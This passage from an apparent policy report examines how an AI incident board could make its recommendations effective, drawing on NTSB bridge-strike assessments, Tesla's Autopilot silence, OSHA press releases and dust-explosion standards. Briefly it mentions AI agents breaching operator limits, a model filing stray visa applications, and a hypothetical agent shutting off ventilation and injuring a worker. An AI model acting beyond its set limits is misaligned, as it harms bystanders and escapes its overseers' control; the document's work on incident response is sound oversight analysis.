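On March 26, 2024, the containership Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers. After a ship brought down part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980, the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) had developed a way to calculate the risk of such a collapse. AASHTO published the method in 1991 for use on new bridges and recommended that all owners also apply it to their existing ones (NTSB, 2025). It repeated the recommendation in 2009. Federal rules have covered new bridges since 1994, but nobody required owners to assess the old ones.

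For each pier, the calculation works roughly like this:

annual frequency of collapse = ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the pier × chance that the pier gives way

Engineers adjust the result for any protection around the pier, repeat the calculation for each type of ship, and add the results. For the most important bridges, the limit is 0.0001, or one expected collapse in 10,000 years. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) puts the Key Bridge at 0.002921, which is one collapse in about 340 years and 29 times the limit. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98% of the total. If the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had done the calculation, it would have known that the bridge was in danger and which piers to protect.

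In March 2025 the NTSB named 68 older bridges and their 30 owners. It asked each owner to do the calculation, report the result and, for any bridge over the limit, draw up and carry out a plan to reduce the risk. In its letters to the owners (NTSB, 2025), the board asked for a reply within 30 days and warned that the public could read all the correspondence and that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply.

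The NTSB then published the answers for each bridge online in its *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The following totals count the entries as of November 25, 2025, eight months after the board named the owners.

| Status | Bridges | Plan to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation finished, under the limit | 22 | Not needed |
| Calculation finished, over the limit | 14 | "In progress" for all 14 |
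| Still calculating | 32 | Pending |
| **Total** | **68** | |

At least one more owner has since finished assessing its bridge's risk of collapse. In July 2026, a report put the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan below the risk threshold, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

The association's general appeals had achieved far less. When the NTSB drew up its list, it found 72 older bridges with enough large ships passing beneath them to warrant an assessment. Owners had recently assessed only four, which the NTSB left off the list. Its requests to named owners produced 36 assessments in eight months, compared with those four recent ones after 34 years of general appeals.

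Naming was not the only reason owners acted. The collapse frightened them, and Maryland hired a consultant to assess its Chesapeake Bay Bridge in the spring of 2024, almost a year before the list came out. The 2025 request was also more precise than the old ones, specifying which bridge each owner should assess, which formula to use and where to send the answer. But the collapse had been in the news for a year by then, and the NTSB still concluded that the 30 owners were probably unaware of their bridges' risk, which suggests that news coverage alone was not enough. Most of these owners apparently needed the urgent recommendation, although Homendy told CBS News that it "shouldn't take an urgent safety recommendation" to get an assessment done.

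The bridge owners supplied the answers, and the NTSB did not check their calculations. The NTSB also made mistakes. At its meeting on November 18, 2025, it named Philadelphia's Betsy Ross Bridge as over the limit when it meant the Benjamin Franklin Bridge. Its report on the collapse lists the New Jersey Turnpike Authority among the owners below the limit, but the online table puts the authority's Newark Bay bridge above it. Outsiders can do some checking. Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping*, estimated the risk of a ship strike for all major American bridges and found it high at 54. A strike does not always cause a collapse, so their list cannot confirm an owner's figure, but it could show which reassuring answers are worth rechecking.

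Calculating a risk is also much cheaper than reducing it. Politico's *These bridges are at risk of disaster* (2026) found that owners had taken few immediate steps. Politico counted 12 bridges over the limit instead of 14, probably because it treated twin spans as one bridge. The Delaware River Port Authority had finished 60% of the design work on new protection for two of its bridges, at a cost of $100 million to $150 million per bridge. Maryland expected to start building $170 million of protection for the Bay Bridge in 2027, but its officials said that only a new bridge would bring the risk below the limit, and its construction might not start until 2032. Other owners told Politico of no new plans. The NTSB's table lists all of these owners as "in progress".

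Maryland's bridge authority told Politico that it had "no regulatory obligation" to improve the Bay Bridge's protection. A House bill would give the owner of a bridge over the limit a year to produce and carry out a plan, or lose federal grants for that bridge, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation. An amendment drafted in May 2026 for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee proposed a federal team to advise owners, much as the NTSB had recommended. When Politico asked Homendy in November 2025 whether the law should require regular assessments, she declined to tell Congress what to do. An AI board that wants legislators to act on its list should probably be more willing to say what the law should require.

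### Tesla's silence

Publicity had far less effect on Tesla. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the road. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and find better ways of sensing whether the driver was paying attention.

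The other five replied. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW were among those that told the board how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board found their responses acceptable, according to Claims Journal. The companies were willing to explain themselves, but that doesn't necessarily mean they changed their cars. Tesla sent no formal reply, but it stayed in regular contact with the NTSB's crash investigators and updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often.

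In February 2020, the board publicly rebuked Tesla at a hearing on another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California. KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash was playing smartphone game, NTSB says* reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chair, singled out Tesla as the only one of the six recipients that had not responded. The NTSB also changed the status of both recommendations to Tesla from "open, await response" to "open, unacceptable", according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*. In October 2021 Homendy, Sumwalt's successor, tried again with a public letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021) quoted her as "deeply concerned" that Tesla had done nothing about the recommendations in four years.

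Tesla's silence did not seem to bother customers or investors. Its share price rose about eightfold in 2020, and its deliveries went from roughly 500,000 cars that year to 936,000 the next. By the time of Homendy's letter, the company had disbanded its media relations department (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*), so reporters could not get a statement. Tesla probably did not reply because its managers saw nobody they needed to satisfy by doing so. Expense is a poor explanation, since a formal reply would have cost very little.

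The 2020 rebuke may have had some influence on Tesla. In May 2021 the company began using the camera inside some of its cars to check whether drivers were watching the road, which partly met the recommendation on sensing attention. But there is no clear link between the rebuke and this change, and five months later Tesla still had not written to the board.

The largest change came from NHTSA, the car safety regulator. In 2020 the NTSB asked it to examine Autopilot for defects. NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not found that an investigation was warranted and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation. But in August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation, citing 12 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation moved to a deeper stage in June 2022, and NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that this stage closed in April 2024.

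In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, while disputing NHTSA's analysis. It sent them new software with more prominent warnings and a temporary lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The update still let people use Autopilot's steering on roads it was not designed for, despite the NTSB's 2017 request to prevent this. NHTSA doubted the remedy enough to open another investigation into whether it worked.

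California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state, brought a case against the company over the name Autopilot. In a December 2025 ruling cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office, a judge found Tesla's marketing of the system deceptive. The department announced in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing. By then a jury had also ordered Tesla to pay damages over an Autopilot crash.

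The two recommendations from 2017 still appear to be open. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page marks several related recommendations as closed, but neither of these.

Naming six carmakers did not fix the problem at Ford, which was not among them. In a report on crashes involving Ford's driver assistance system, the NTSB (2026) found limitations in how the system monitored drivers and deficiencies in how Ford had deployed it. The Transportation Department did no better. In 2017 the board asked it to define the data that automated vehicles should record in a crash, but a 2026 letter signed by Homendy shows that the board closed that request as unacceptable and replaced it.

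### Press releases about workplace safety

Neither case shows how much publicity contributes by itself, because nobody knows what the bridge owners or Tesla would have done without it. The economist Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) measured this effect in workplace safety by studying press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces and fines employers that break its rules.

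From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally issued a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A factory facing a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one facing $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared what happened near workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. Since the penalties were almost the same, any difference should come from the publicity.

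After OSHA named a workplace in a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Those workplaces also had fewer injuries, so they seem to have become safer. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

An AI board should not expect an improvement close to 73%, because each of those press releases announced a penalty for breaking a binding rule. A neighboring factory learned that OSHA was active in the area and that the same fault could cost it $40,000 too. The comparison at the cutoff shows that publicity had an effect beyond that of the fine, but not what publicity would achieve without a fine. Johnson could measure the improvement only because OSHA's inspectors had the legal right to enter the other workplaces and count violations.

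Johnson found signs that employers were worried mainly about how their own workers would react. If so, part of the effect might carry over to AI developers, whose researchers can easily find other jobs. But OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, and many employers had probably thought little about inspections until a neighbor appeared in the news. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they already follow one another's incidents closely, so they would learn little from a press release.

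### Grading AI developers

Several groups already publish grades for AI developers. The best known is probably the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. In July 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and two Chinese developers got Fs. In December 2025 OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, and no company outside the top three got more than a D. No developer scored above a D in either edition for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

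Those small improvements are weak evidence that the index changed anything. The grades are the panel's opinions, and a company can move up a third of a grade because the panel or the questions changed. A company that dislikes its grade can also point out that the institute is a campaigner.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, used a stricter method, scoring 16 companies against a detailed list based on promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have good security that it hasn't made public. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, because a full description of the defenses would help a thief.

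The clearest sign of a scorecard changing behavior comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks which of 100 items of information a developer has published about a model. The average score was 37 in October 2023. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and each company disclosed an average of about 17 items it had not published before. The average score rose to 58, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed some of the items and included different companies, so the real fall is probably smaller, but the earlier gains did not last. A developer can also score well with a dangerous product, because the index measures only what developers publish.

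Deadlines have produced some results too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. When it missed that date, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out and the technology press reported it. The final version appeared in August 2025. By then xAI had also agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for a framework of this kind, so the public criticism may have had less influence than the code.

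### How an AI board should name recipients

The board should automatically name any recipient that misses a deadline. The NTSB expected an answer from Tesla within 90 days but did not rebuke the company at a hearing until more than two years later, by which time the rebuke looked like part of a quarrel. If the board publishes every missed deadline the next morning, it will be harder to accuse it of singling out one company. The chief coroner for England and Wales already publishes a list of organizations that fail to answer coroners' safety reports in time.

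An investigation board should report compliance in the same place as refusal. The NTSB's bridge table includes 22 bridges whose owners had good news. Including them gives owners a reason to answer and makes the remaining gaps easier to see. Credit is also one of the few rewards a board without money or legal power can offer.

The measure should be one the public can check, or at least one an outsider has checked. The limit for bridges existed long before the NTSB's list, so bridge owners could not complain that the board had invented a standard to embarrass them. A letter grade for "safety culture" would lead to arguments about the grade itself.

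Suppose an AI board had sent the logging recommendation to four developers, with the same check of 60 random tests at each. It could publish the results like this.

| Developer | Answered by the deadline | Tests without a complete record | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 of 60 | Outside examiner |
| B | Yes | 4 of 60 | Outside examiner |
| C | Yes | None, according to the company | Nobody |
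| D | No | Unknown | Nobody |

Developer C may keep records as good as A's, but the table shows that nobody has confirmed it. B looks worse than C even though it let the examiner in, so the board should explain beside the table that B's result is more trustworthy. Otherwise companies would benefit from refusing inspection. The board should also send each developer its row a few days before publication and correct any factual errors. This check might have prevented the false listing of the Betsy Ross Bridge.

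Before publishing, the board needs to work out who would act on the table. Tesla's buyers ignored the NTSB, and most chatbot users would probably ignore an AI board. A hospital or bank choosing between two developers might use the table, especially if the board sent it directly to the purchasing department. If no reader is likely to act on it, the board would do better to press a recipient with legal power over the developer, as the NTSB did when it pressed NHTSA to examine Autopilot.

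### Whether naming makes companies less candid

Companies might tell investigators less if they expect public criticism. This would hurt an AI board more than it hurts the NTSB, because a board without legal powers can investigate only on the developer's terms, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. A developer that had just ranked last in a table might refuse the next investigation.

Tesla's case offers some reassurance that companies named in public will still cooperate with investigators. Tesla gave the NTSB information about crashes while ignoring its recommendations, and the NTSB reported both publicly. The NTSB did remove Tesla as a participant in the Mountain View investigation, but that was because Musk had released information about the crash against the rules. Still, Tesla knew that NHTSA could demand its data anyway, so it had less to gain from withholding information from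 investigators than an AI developer would.

The board can reduce the problem by separating what people tell investigators from what the company does after the report. Interviews, internal messages and technical secrets would stay confidential except where the findings depend on them. The recommendation, the company's answer and the result of any check would be public. The table would name companies but never employees, so an engineer who admitted missing an alarm would not appear in it. The board and the company should agree to these terms in writing before the investigation starts, when the company does not yet know how bad the findings will be.

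Some companies will want more secrecy than that. When NHTSA questioned Tesla about Autopilot in 2021, Tesla asked the agency to keep the entire answer confidential. An AI board could accept a confidential annex for material such as details that would help an attacker, but it should follow the NTSB in treating a wholly confidential answer as no answer. If a developer refuses to let investigators in because it might be named later, the board should publish the refusal. That may not change the developer's mind, but its customers and staff would know that nobody from outside had investigated.

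## Turning findings into technical standards

A board that names four developers in a public table can influence only those four. A company that starts training large models next year will not be in the table, and its engineers may never read the board's report. The board can reach such companies by getting its recommendation into a consensus standard, a technical document that the members of a private or international standards body agree on. Companies are free to ignore a standard until a law, contract or court relies on it, so the board has to get the right text written and then find someone who will require companies to follow it. For example, no one required the owners of older bridges to use the 1991 method for calculating collapse risk, and hardly any did.

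### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

| Route | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law or building code | A government names the standard in a law or code, and inspectors enforce it | The law usually fixes one edition, and inspectors may never come |
| Contract | A buyer makes compliance a condition of the sale | It covers only what the contract covers, and the buyer has to check |
| Insurance | An insurer asks for compliance before it offers cover, or charges less for it | The insurer has to understand the hazard |
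| Certification | An outside auditor confirms compliance, and customers ask for the certificate | The auditor may look only at documents |
| Court | An injured person cites the standard as evidence of what reasonable care required | It works only after someone is hurt, and the court may disagree |

In the United States, building and fire codes combine texts written by private organizations. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes a model fire code, which states and cities adopt as law. That code refers to more detailed standards from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). A fire marshal can then hold a factory to requirements written by these organizations rather than by legislators.

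### Seventeen years of asking for a dust rule

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which Congress created in 1990, regularly sends recommendations to standards bodies. Its longest campaign concerns dust explosions. Fine dust from sugar, flour, plastic or aluminum can explode when enough of it hangs in the air and something ignites it. The first blast often shakes more dust off beams and ceilings, and that dust feeds a bigger explosion.

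In 2003, three dust explosions killed 14 people at factories in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana. The CSB responded with a national study, published in November 2006. It identified 281 dust incidents between 1980 and 2005 that had killed 119 workers and injured 718, according to the CSB's *Combustible Dust Investigations*. The study concluded, as the CSB (2018) later summarized it, that engineers had known for decades how to prevent such explosions, but that no comprehensive federal standard required companies to do so. The board asked OSHA, the workplace safety agency, to write a rule based on the NFPA's standards. Reliable Plant's *CSB approves final report on combustible dust hazards* noted that the law required the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, to respond within 180 days but not to agree.

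OSHA started an inspection program for dusty workplaces in October 2007. Four months later sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA announced in April 2009 that it would write a rule, and the CSB repeated its request that September. OSHA held public meetings but kept postponing the next required step, consulting a panel of small businesses. The CSB's *Rulemaking Watch* records that the panel's date moved from December 2014 to February 2016, then to August, then to October.

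Explosions and fires at two metal powder plants killed another eight workers in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 the CSB voted to rate OSHA's response unacceptable, but said it kept the recommendations open because it was encouraged by OSHA's comments that the agency might still act. OSHA withdrew the rule in 2017, citing a lack of resources and other priorities. That May, explosions at the Didion corn mill in Wisconsin killed five of the 19 employees on the night shift and injured the other 14, according to the CSB.

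In December 2023 the CSB again asked OSHA for a dust rule, replacing four older requests with one. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists 13 things the rule should cover, such as training, building design and outside audits. The CSB (2023) found that OSHA had no dust rule on its agenda at the time, or even on its list of long-term projects.

### What the fire standards did instead

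In December 2011 the CSB also asked the ICC to make the NFPA's dust standards mandatory in the model fire code. The 2018 edition did so by stating that they "shall be complied with", and the CSB (2018) closed the recommendation as acceptable a little over six years after making it. DEKRA's *International Fire Code Requires Compliance with NFPA 652* explains that the change covers existing factories as well as new ones, and that 42 states use or have adapted the code. DEKRA sells dust safety services, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound broad, and states adopt new editions at different times. Still, the NFPA standard requires a factory to work out where its dust could gather and ignite, which is much of what the CSB wanted from OSHA.

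Other recipients of the Imperial Sugar recommendations also acted. The company applied NFPA standards to its rebuilt refinery, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Only One CSB Imperial Sugar Recommendation Still Open* (2016). EHS Today's *Only OSHA Has Not Adopted Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* reported that the company's insurer, Zurich, began teaching the engineers who inspect clients' factories how to recognize dust hazards, and that a food auditing firm and the bakers' trade association developed training and audit materials. An association of corporate risk managers refused its recommendation but gave reasons that persuaded the board.

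Even OSHA can make some use of the standards. Under its general duty clause, it can cite an employer for a hazard that no specific OSHA rule covers. It has to show that the employer or industry recognized the hazard, that the hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy existed. OSHA's *Combustible Dust* explains that consensus standards can help it make that case. But OSHA has to make the case against each employer separately, and a rule would spare it most of that work.

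The fire standards therefore gave many factories a legal duty that the federal government had failed to create, but enforcement is weak. Fire officials surveyed for the CSB's 2006 study rarely inspected industrial sites, and making a clause in the code mandatory does not fund more inspectors. The Didion mill exploded even though the NFPA already had a standard for dust in food processing. None of this shows whether dust explosions have become rarer. After 2006, the board investigated fatal accidents at four companies, in which 27 people died in total.

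Standards bodies can move faster when the request is narrow. In June 2009 gas exploded at a ConAgra food plant in North Carolina while workers were clearing the air from a new pipe. CSB staff worked with the ICC on an emergency change to the fuel gas code. The change dealt with one procedure and didn't require agreement on how to run an entire factory. It was approved in September 2010, less than 16 months after the accident, according to the CSB.

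### Texas City and the oil industry's own standards

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. The CSB found that BP's managers had judged the refinery's safety by its rate of personal injuries, such as falls. That rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The board also found that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

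In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write two consensus standards together. API is also a standards body, so the industry that would have to follow the standards ran the process for writing them. The union left the drafting committees in 2009, complaining that industry representatives outnumbered everyone else. API published both standards in 2010 without the union.

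*RP 754* sorts safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and Tier 2 smaller ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, such as a pressure valve opening, and Tier 4 covers weaknesses in management, such as overdue inspections. Companies report the first two tiers publicly and keep the others for internal use. *RP 755* covers fatigue and recommends limits on consecutive shifts.

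CSB investigators thought both documents fell short. The public gets the least useful warning signs, because serious leaks at any one refinery are too rare to show whether it is becoming more dangerous. The investigators considered the limits in the fatigue document too generous and objected that much of its text used "should" where it needed "shall".

The criticism was fair, but the fatigue document did limit consecutive shifts. It allows up to 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts while a refinery is shut for maintenance, which is a lot, but a refinery that followed it could not routinely schedule 29. The industry also has common definitions for the indicators, so outsiders can now compare companies' figures.

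API did better with a simpler request. The people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary office trailers parked close to the unit that exploded. The board asked API in October 2005 for a standard on where refineries may put trailers, and API published one in June 2007. Moving a trailer costs far less than hiring enough operators to shorten their working week.

A regulator can also endorse an API standard without making it compulsory. After an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the NTSB asked API for a standard on safety management systems for pipelines, and API published *RP 1173* in 2015. In March 2025, the pipeline regulator issued a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt it. The bulletin makes it harder for an operator to claim not to know about the standard, but inspectors cannot fine one for declining to use it.

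### The Chemical Safety Board's record and prospects

The CSB's latest count, from the summer of 2026, shows 1,054 recommendations, of which 927 (88%) are closed and 127 are open. In May, 116 of 1,035 were open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). Some of the closed recommendations were never adopted, including the four dust recommendations to OSHA that the board replaced in 2023, although OSHA never wrote the rule.

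The count combines companies, agencies and standards bodies, but individual cases show that a standard can take much longer. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists a 2003 request for the ICC to tighten its fire code on matters such as automatic fire detection at sites without round-the-clock staff. The request is still open after 23 years, though the CSB rates the ICC's response as acceptable. In May 2026 the board asked a molasses company and a corn refiners' trade association to improve or circulate safety information about syrup, and it closed both recommendations as acceptable within months.

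The board itself may not last. By law it should have five members, but it has had only two since July 2025, which its inspector general called one of its top management challenges, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Both members' five-year terms end in early 2027. The Trump administration wants to close the board, a plan that *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) connected with a fatal chemical tank failure in Washington State. Congress has so far disagreed and gave the board $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Safety+Health's *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’*. An administration cannot repeal the statute that established the board, but it can leave seats empty and request no funding.

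If the CSB closed, the dust requirements would stay in the fire code and the trailer standard would stay in use. This is an advantage over recommendations to companies, which nobody would follow up after the board closed.

### Who could write the standard for AI

An AI board could send a recommendation to four main bodies. The table shows what each had produced on incidents by December 2026.

| Body | Work on incidents | Time needed | Who decides |
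|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI, includes a plan for telling users about incidents | About three years for a new standard | National standards bodies, with one vote each |
| CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts | A draft quality standard (2025) for the AI Act, which requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents | The first AI standards missed their April 2025 deadline | National standards bodies, with weighted votes in the final ballot |
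| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency without regulatory powers | A general guide to cyber incidents (2025), joint practices for AI agents and a workshop report (both 2026) | 12 months from draft to final text for the 2025 guide | NIST, after public comment |
| Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers | An agreement between members to share information on threats and vulnerabilities (2025) | No fixed timetable | Member companies |

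An AI incident board would have no vote in the standards bodies. To start work at ISO, it would have to persuade a national body, such as the American National Standards Institute, to propose a new standard, and then persuade enough other countries to support it. The standard would have influence almost everywhere, but the model in the original incident would be out of use long before it was published.

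European standards can have more legal force than the others. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it counts as complying with the matching part of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. If a recommendation concerns a developer's internal tests, the board should ask the Commission to update that code.

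The Frontier Model Forum could reach the right companies within weeks, and they would probably take its advice seriously because they would have written it. That also makes it the wrong place to settle issues they would rather avoid.

NIST is probably the best place to start. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update NIST's guide to cyber incidents and explore new material for model developers. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the current administration uses for advanced AI.) A well-supported recommendation would reach staff while they were deciding what to write.

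### The October 2026 practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the most detailed American text on the subject so far, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published it on October 16, 2026, three months after the Hugging Face incident.

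The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects no outsiders. The definition excludes agents that misbehave because an attacker tricked them. The document also defines near misses, which did not become incidents but easily could have. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets the definition of a control incident, though California's reporting law did not cover it.

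The ten practices follow an incident from start to finish:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitoring itself works.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- **Report:** work with those affected, notify the government and inform the public.

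Some of the detail in the practices is good. Under these practices, developers should route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, run drills, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Hoefer points out that the practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a written report after an incident, all of which an AI board's investigators would need.

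But the practices leave much to the developer. Each organization is to set its own criteria for incident severity, and the document lists a severity score among the subjects for future work. Several practices apply only "where possible". Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The NSA (2026) said in its announcement that the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, and they can do little more without a law.

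California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, could make some of this binding. Developers must explain in those frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. But a developer could mention the October practices and still commit to very little. Federal agencies could go further by writing the practices into their contracts for AI services.

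### Objections to relying on standards

**Industry controls the drafting.** This happened with the fatigue standard, and AI developers have even more of an advantage because few outsiders know how they run their tests. A standard written without the industry would be unworkable, so companies should have a seat on the committee, but they don't need a majority. The NFPA allows no single interest group more than a third of the seats on a technical committee. An AI board should look for a similar limit and, before drafting starts, publish the minimum it would accept so that everyone can see what the committee removed. Without these safeguards, industry control remains a valid objection.

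Committees often reach agreement by replacing a requirement with a suggestion. Someone else can make the suggestion compulsory later, as the ICC did with the NFPA's dust standards, but this only helps if the original text is specific. A contract that requires a developer to "monitor agents appropriately" is as vague as the standard it was copied from. A board should therefore care more about precise wording than about whether the first edition is mandatory.

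**Standards can take too long to write.** *National Fire Protection Association 660* (Edwards, 2025), written by a member of an NFPA dust committee, reports that merging six dust standards into one, *NFPA 660*, took ten years. An AI developer might replace its models many times in that period. Regulation can be even slower, since OSHA produced no dust rule in 17 years. The ConAgra case and the October practices suggest that a narrow text can be published within months. For AI, speed depends on choosing a body that can publish quickly and asking for something that will still make sense for the next model, such as keeping records.

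**People have to pay to read them.** ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. Developers can easily afford that, but it might be a burden for a journalist, a victim or a small research group, who are the people most likely to point out that a company is breaking the standard. In 2023 an American appeals court let a nonprofit post standards that governments had made part of the law, and in 2024 the EU's top court ordered access to several standards that supported EU legislation. Neither ruling applies to purely voluntary standards. NIST's publications are free, and the NFPA lets anyone read its standards online, so a board could make free reading access a condition of its support.

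**Certificates reward paperwork.** This objection should worry an AI board most.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI, not how its models behave. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certification, more than a year before its model filed the stray visa applications. The certification was never a guarantee against such an incident, but a customer could easily have thought it was.

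In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audits of AI developers could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to see confidential information, examine the whole company and not just its products, and automatically withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change. They also suggest that governments require such audits when they buy AI. A certificate on these terms would be worth having, but it would need an auditor who tests samples and can afford to fail a client. This is one argument for licensing private auditors.

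### Taking the logging recommendation to a standards body

Suppose the AI board wants every developer to follow the logging recommendation that it sent to four of them. The October practices already call for evidence and secure logs, so the board would not have to argue for the principle. It could ask NIST to add this:

> The developer shall keep a complete record of every internal test in which an agent can use tools, for at least 12 months, where neither the agent nor the staff running the test can alter it.

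NIST's documents are voluntary, so "shall" would bind only those who had agreed to follow the text. The board would therefore ask a large federal buyer at the same time to put the clause in its next AI contracts. It would include the check of 60 random tests, because a purchasing department is unlikely to devise its own.

The board could take the clause to ISO once a few developers had used it for a year. By then it would know whether 12 months was long enough and how much storage cost, and national bodies could use that evidence when they voted. The board could also fix any serious problems the developers had found before the clause spread to dozens of countries.

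The original recommendations to the four developers should stay open while the standard is being developed. A developer may offer to wait for the standard, which sounds cooperative but could delay the work by three years. The board should rate that response unacceptable unless the developer starts keeping the records in the meantime.

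## Using liability and insurance

A developer can usually reject a recommendation without immediate consequences. But it may have to pay damages later if the hazard injures someone and a court learns that the developer had been warned. An AI board could rely partly on that prospect in place of legal power. Insurers would pay some of the damages, so they might also require a developer to adopt the board's recommendations before selling it cover. In American transport, however, Congress has deliberately made it hard to use an accident board's work against a company in court.

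### What juries may not hear

Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over a matter the report mentions. Section 7412(r)(6)(G) of Title 42 applies the same rule to the conclusions, findings and recommendations of the Chemical Safety Board.

Such rules help to keep witnesses candid, but courts have put more weight on the board's own freedom. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) quotes an earlier decision saying that Congress wanted the NTSB to speak freely, without weighing how each word might help one side in a lawsuit. If litigants could use the board's recommendations, they would try to influence them in advance. Some are well placed to do so. The pilots' association AOPA notes in *The impact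 of NTSB reports in civil litigation* that manufacturers get access to investigations and give input on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely do.

The rule still leaves plaintiffs plenty of evidence. Courts admit NTSB investigators' factual reports, which describe what the investigators found without naming a cause. Plaintiffs can also demand a company's internal messages and show that it knew of earlier accidents.

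Unlike the NTSB, an AI board would not be created by statute, so no statute would keep its reports out of court. The ordinary rules of evidence would still exclude some of its work. A report offered to prove that a product was dangerous is hearsay, a statement made outside court that the other side cannot test by cross-examination. American courts make an exception for official investigations, but it probably would not cover a private board. Courts can exclude even official reports, as the judge did with all the investigation materials in the lawsuits over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But the hearsay rule does not apply if the plaintiff uses a recommendation letter only to show that the company received it. An AI board's recommendation could therefore reach a jury more easily than one from the NTSB.

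### How a refusal could add to the damages

Suppose an AI board recommends that a developer stop its agents from changing the settings of physical equipment without human approval, and the developer refuses. A year later, one of its agents turns off a warehouse's ventilation to save electricity, and fumes injure a worker. The recommendation could help the worker's case in several ways, and the developer's shareholders might also have a case.

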